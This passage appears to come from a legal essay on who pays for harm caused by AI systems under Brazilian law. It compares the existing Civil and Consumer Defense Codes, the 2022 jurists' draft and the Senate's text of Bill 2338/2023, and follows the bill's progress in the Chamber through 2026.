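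One reason to accept fault in the applicant's case is that an employer's choices are easier to judge by a standard of care than a car's split-second error. Teffé and Medon use work by the American author McKenzie Raub to explain how those choices can produce the bias. The employer defines a "good" employee by measures such as sales or length of service and trains the system on its past hiring decisions, so old prejudices pass into the system. Teffé and Medon add that employees who feed an algorithm bad data may also be liable. But the applicant rarely sees the data or her rivals' scores, so under a plain fault rule she would lose for lack of evidence. Presumed fault would suit her better, since the employer would have to show how it chose and tested the system.

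### Whether existing law is enough

Tepedino and Silva hold that existing law, properly interpreted, is usually enough, and later writers have reached similar conclusions. Sousa finds the present rules generally satisfactory even for unforeseeable behavior. Consumers can rely on the concept of defect, and parties on an equal footing can use the risk clause or Article 931 of the Civil Code, which makes businesses liable without fault for harm from products they put into circulation. Billwiller also sees no need for a separate law of robotics.

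Medon agrees with much of this. Like Tepedino and Silva, he wants the answer to depend on the type of system and its use. But he treats their view as a question to investigate, and the dissertation's abstract also reports the opposing argument, that traditional rules are inadequate for the growing risks of autonomous systems. That argument is his reason for studying compulsory insurance and compensation funds. These address the problem that a victim with a good legal claim may find nobody able to pay it, which interpreting the risk clause or the Consumer Defense Code cannot solve.

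## Who pays: developers, suppliers and operators

Several people usually have a hand in an AI system, and a victim has to know which of them to sue. Teffé and Medon collected eight candidates from earlier writers:

- the owner of the intellectual property in the system;
- the producer of a device that runs on AI, or the designer of the AI;
- the supplier, seller or intermediary;
- whoever exploits the system commercially;
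- the owner of the device;
- the user;
- whoever trained the machine;
- the robot itself.

They saw no general answer yet. In their view, the choice depends on who was involved, what duties each had, and how autonomous the system was.

Medon's book offers solidarity as a guiding principle but does not name a fixed defendant. Combined with his view that risk should follow interest, the principle narrows the list of possible defendants a little. A company that sells a system is an obvious payer, while a worker who labeled its training data for an hourly wage is not, although both contributed to it. But a taxi company, its software supplier and its passengers all benefit from a self-driving taxi, and the principle of solidarity does not settle which of them should pay first.

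### Joint and several liability

Brazilian lawyers use the word *solidariedade* both for the constitutional ideal of solidarity and for joint and several liability, under which the victim can demand the whole sum from any one of the people liable. Under Article 265 of the Civil Code, joint and several liability must come from a statute or an agreement, so courts may not presume it from the constitutional ideal alone.

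When a consumer is harmed, Article 7 of the Consumer Defense Code makes everyone who contributed to the harm jointly and severally liable. Article 25 repeats the rule for products and services and voids contract terms that exclude or reduce the duty to compensate. If a faulty part caused the harm, Article 25 makes both the maker of the part and the company that built it into the product liable. If courts treat software as a component, someone harmed by a self-driving car could sue either the carmaker or the company that wrote its vision software.

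Whoever pays can recover from the others according to their part in causing the harm, under Article 13 of the same code. Article 88 allows a separate lawsuit for this, so the victim does not have to wait while the companies dispute their shares. Outside consumer relations, Article 942 of the Civil Code likewise makes each of those who jointly cause a harm liable for all of it.

This order of events suits opaque systems. The victim must still show that the defendant she sues is one of those liable, but she does not have to work out how much each contributed. The companies hold the records and can settle that among themselves. The drawback is that a company with a small part in the accident may have to pay for all of it if the others have no money.

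### Robots, insurance and funds

Legal personality would let a court order a robot to pay damages, but a robot has no money of its own, so people would still have to fund it. If they gave it too little, the victim would not be fully compensated, while the people behind the robot would keep their own assets, much as shareholders do when a company fails. This is hard to reconcile with Medon's view that a human interest must always bear the risk, and in his dissertation he finds compulsory insurance more promising.

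In early 2017, a European Parliament resolution suggested compulsory insurance for robots and, in the long run, a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated ones. Teffé and Medon quote a 2017 text in which Teffé explains that the insurance would follow the model of car insurance but would have to cover more than human acts and errors, because harm can originate anywhere in the chain of responsibility. A guarantee fund could pay where no policy applies.

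Insurance protects the victim when a defendant cannot pay, and a fund protects her when a system is uninsured or its owner cannot be traced. Liability rules are still necessary with both in place. Legislators must decide whether manufacturers or owners have to buy the policy, and that choice affects how the cost is spread. Policies also have limits, so a badly injured person may still need a solvent defendant to pay the rest. The resolution suggested limiting the liability of those who pay into a fund, which would conflict with full reparation unless the fund covered the remainder.

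### The commission's draft

The Commission of Jurists, of which Medon was one of eighteen members, submitted its draft in December 2022. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva chaired the commission and Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) contains the draft and the commission's reasons. The liability chapter, Articles 27 to 29, does not create compulsory insurance or a fund. The draft also does not allow a robot to be a defendant, since one of its principles is that responsibility must be traceable to a natural or legal person.

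Article 27 requires a supplier or operator whose AI system causes harm to repair it in full, "regardless of the degree of autonomy of the system". The harm may be financial or moral, individual or collective. Suppliers and operators of high-risk and excessive-risk systems are strictly liable. For all other systems, the commission chose presumed fault, with the burden of proof reversed in the victim's favor.

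The draft bans excessive-risk systems, such as those that exploit a child's vulnerability to induce dangerous behavior. Article 17 lists fourteen high-risk uses, including medical diagnosis, credit scoring, recruitment, and self-driving vehicles that could injure people. A job applicant rejected by a biased algorithm would therefore have a strict liability claim, whereas under the existing codes she would probably have to prove fault. Voice generators are not on the list, so in the São Paulo announcer's case fault would have been presumed.

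Article 18 lets a public authority add new uses to the list, and its criteria include low transparency and harm that a similar system has already caused. Opacity could therefore become a reason for strict liability, as well as an obstacle to proving fault. But suppliers first classify their own systems before launch, which gives them a reason to choose the lower category. The authority can correct the classification, but the liability chapter does not specify which rule governs harm that happened before the correction.

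Under Article 28, suppliers and operators escape liability if they prove one of two things:

- they did not put the system into circulation, use it or profit from it;
- the harm came exclusively from the victim, a third party or an external event outside the ordinary risks of their business.

The draft is stricter than the Consumer Defense Code in that the supplier of a high-risk system cannot avoid liability by proving that the system had no defect, a defense the Code gives manufacturers. The draft's reference to profit is also close to Medon's idea that whoever benefits from a system should bear its risk. It is less clear whether an operator could avoid liability by calling the supplier a "third party" and blaming it for everything, or whether a supplier could do the same to an operator. If so, the victim would again have to find out which of them was responsible.

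Article 29 of the draft keeps the Consumer Defense Code in force for consumer relations, alongside the draft's other rules. A toy robot that injures its owner's child would fall into the presumed-fault category, but the family could still rely on strict liability under consumer law. Presumed fault would therefore matter mostly to people without a consumer claim.

### Developers who are neither suppliers nor operators

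The draft defines a supplier as a person or organization, public or private, that develops an AI system, "directly or by commission", to market it or use it in a service under its own name or brand. The supplier need not charge for it. An operator is anyone who uses a system in their own name or for their own benefit, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

Suppose a bank hires a software house to build a credit-scoring system, which the bank then runs under its own brand. The bank is both the supplier, because it had the system developed for its own service, and the operator. The software house may be neither, even though it wrote all the code. It could count as a supplier only if handing the system to one client amounted to marketing it under its own name. A later article on codes of good practice refers to "developers and operators", but the draft never defines developers.

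A victim could still sue the software house under the existing codes, and the bank could try to recover from it through their contract. But the draft's strict liability would not apply to the software house. The same is true of a freelancer who trains a model for somebody else. This is defensible, since the bank chose the project, profits from it and is easy for the victim to find. It works less well if the bank is a shell company and the developer has all the money.

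The exception for personal use has a larger effect. Someone who uses their own self-driving car for family trips is not an operator, so an injured pedestrian would have to sue the supplier under the draft or the owner under ordinary law. A fleet company that ran the same car would be strictly liable. A company can insure itself and spread the cost more easily, which explains this difference better than Medon's principle alone, because the private owner also benefits from the car.

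### A loss of R$100,000

Under the strict liability paragraph of Article 27, suppliers and operators are liable for harm *na medida de sua participação*, "to the extent of their participation" in it. This closing phrase could undo much of the paragraph's effect.

Suppose a hiring algorithm wrongly rejects an applicant and a court values her loss at R$100,000. The court attributes 60 percent to the insolvent start-up that supplied the software, 30 percent to the recruitment agency that ran it and 10 percent to the employer that relied on the ranking.

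Under joint and several liability, the applicant can collect the whole sum from the employer, which can then seek reimbursement from the agency for its part. Article 283 of the Civil Code divides an insolvent debtor's share equally among the others, so each pays R$30,000 on top of its own share. If each defendant owes only its own share, the applicant collects only R$40,000.

| | Share of the harm | Final cost under joint and several liability | Final cost if each owes only its share |
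|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up (insolvent) | 60% | R$0 | R$0 |
| Agency | 30% | R$60,000 | R$30,000 |
| Employer | 10% | R$40,000 | R$10,000 |
| Applicant | none | R$0 | R$60,000 |

The employer can fairly complain about the first result, since it pays four times its share. But the applicant contributed nothing to the harm, and on the second reading she bears more of it than the agency and the employer together. Even if all three companies were solvent, she might have to sue each one and argue about percentages that depend on how an opaque system works.

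A court could interpret the draft in a way that avoids this. Brazil's 2018 data protection law uses almost the same words for the later stage, when a defendant who has paid the victim recovers from the others. Under the same interpretation, each company would owe the victim full compensation, and participation would matter only between the companies. This fits the duty of full reparation at the start of Article 27.

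The wording makes that reading difficult, however. The paragraph concerns liability for the harm, not recovery between defendants, and the commission's reasons, reproduced in the Senado Federal report, refer to "the participation of each one". A defendant could add that the law does not presume joint and several liability. The phrase also appears only in the paragraph on strict liability, so victims of lower-risk systems could still invoke the general rule of Article 942 and, oddly, might recover more reliably than victims of high-risk ones.

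Mulholland sees merit in the phrase because, she argues, it reflects how many developers, trainers, infrastructure providers and operators contribute to one system, and is an attempt to set a measure for their liability. That is a good reason to divide the cost between them once the victim has been paid, but it does not justify making the victim bear the share of any that goes bankrupt. As drafted, the phrase weakens full reparation, which one added sentence on joint and several liability would have prevented.

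### The Senate's text

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the draft as Bill 2338/2023. The Senate adopted a substitute text on December 10, 2024, over the recorded opposition of four senators, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on March 17, 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The new liability chapter, which Mulholland analyzes, runs from Article 35 to Article 39:

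- Article 35 leaves harm in consumer relations to the Consumer Defense Code.
- Article 36 leaves other harm from systems that AI agents exploit or use to the Civil Code and special laws. In choosing the regime, the judge must consider the system's autonomy and degree of risk, and whether the parties already have a liability regime of their own.
- Article 37 requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof when the victim is at a disadvantage or when the way the system works makes proof excessively onerous.
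- Article 38 keeps participants in regulatory test environments liable for the harm they cause.
- Article 39 preserves liability rules in special laws, such as those on medical or environmental harm.

The commission had made a system's autonomy irrelevant to the duty to compensate. Article 36 makes it a criterion for choosing the liability regime, but does not specify whether greater autonomy favours strict or fault-based liability. A claimant can argue that a highly autonomous system is unpredictable and calls for strict liability, while the defendant can reply that nobody was in control, so nobody was at fault. The risk criterion is easier to use, since a high-risk classification would help a claimant show that an activity is risky by nature under the risk clause. However, the classification would not guarantee that result, whereas under the commission's draft it did.

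### Whether the change is a step back

Mulholland thinks the Senate took a significant step back. The commission's two regimes, she says, gave companies a reason to assess risks, document decisions and prevent harm, because their liability depended on doing so. The Senate's text no longer ties liability to those steps. It also leaves judges to work out the standards case by case, which she expects to produce fragmented and possibly contradictory decisions. She suspects the change serves companies that wanted to avoid stricter liability, and she warns that victims without technical experts or money will struggle to sue large technology firms.

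Medon's strongest point is about predictability. Under the draft, a hospital that bought a diagnostic system would have known it was strictly liable and could have insured itself accordingly. It would have to guess how a judge will weigh the criteria under Article 36. Medon's comparison with the European Union is less convincing. The EU's AI Act classifies systems by risk, as Medon notes, but it uses the classes to set safety duties and fines, not to decide who compensates victims.

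The Senate's text may be better for victims on two points. Article 37 covers all the requirements of liability, including the causal link, whereas the commission reversed the burden of proof only for systems outside the high-risk categories. Mulholland considers Article 37 an advance but wants clearer criteria for when proof is too difficult. The return to the codes also restores ordinary joint and several liability. The applicant in the example above could collect the full R$100,000 from the employer if she first established its liability, which might require proving fault unless the judge reversed the burden.

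The argument for relying on the existing codes is based on continuity. Tepedino and Silva think existing law is usually enough and would accept new legislation only where it is indispensable. General rules also avoid disputes about whether a list covers a particular system, and they can adapt to uses nobody foresaw in 2022.

Mulholland accepts that a special law is not always superior to a general one. She objects to a chapter that mostly repeats what the codes already provide. That criticism is fair for Articles 35 and 39, since little would change if Congress deleted them, but less fair for Article 37, which would help in the cases where opacity now defeats a claim.

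Medon praised the bill in his Chamber slides after the Senate had rewritten its liability chapter. But he was defending the bill as a whole, so his praise is not evidence that he prefers the new rules to the ones he helped draft.

### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Chamber has moved slowly. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that Motta also wanted an understanding with the Senate first. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by mid-July the Chamber had put off the vote until after the October elections.

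On October 1 the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (Senado Notícias, 2026). It was still a proposal in early November, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) described its rules on paying copyright holders. If the Chamber amends the text, the bill must return to the Senate, which helps explain why Motta wanted an agreement in advance. Until Congress finishes, victims have to sue under the two codes and cannot rely on Article 37.
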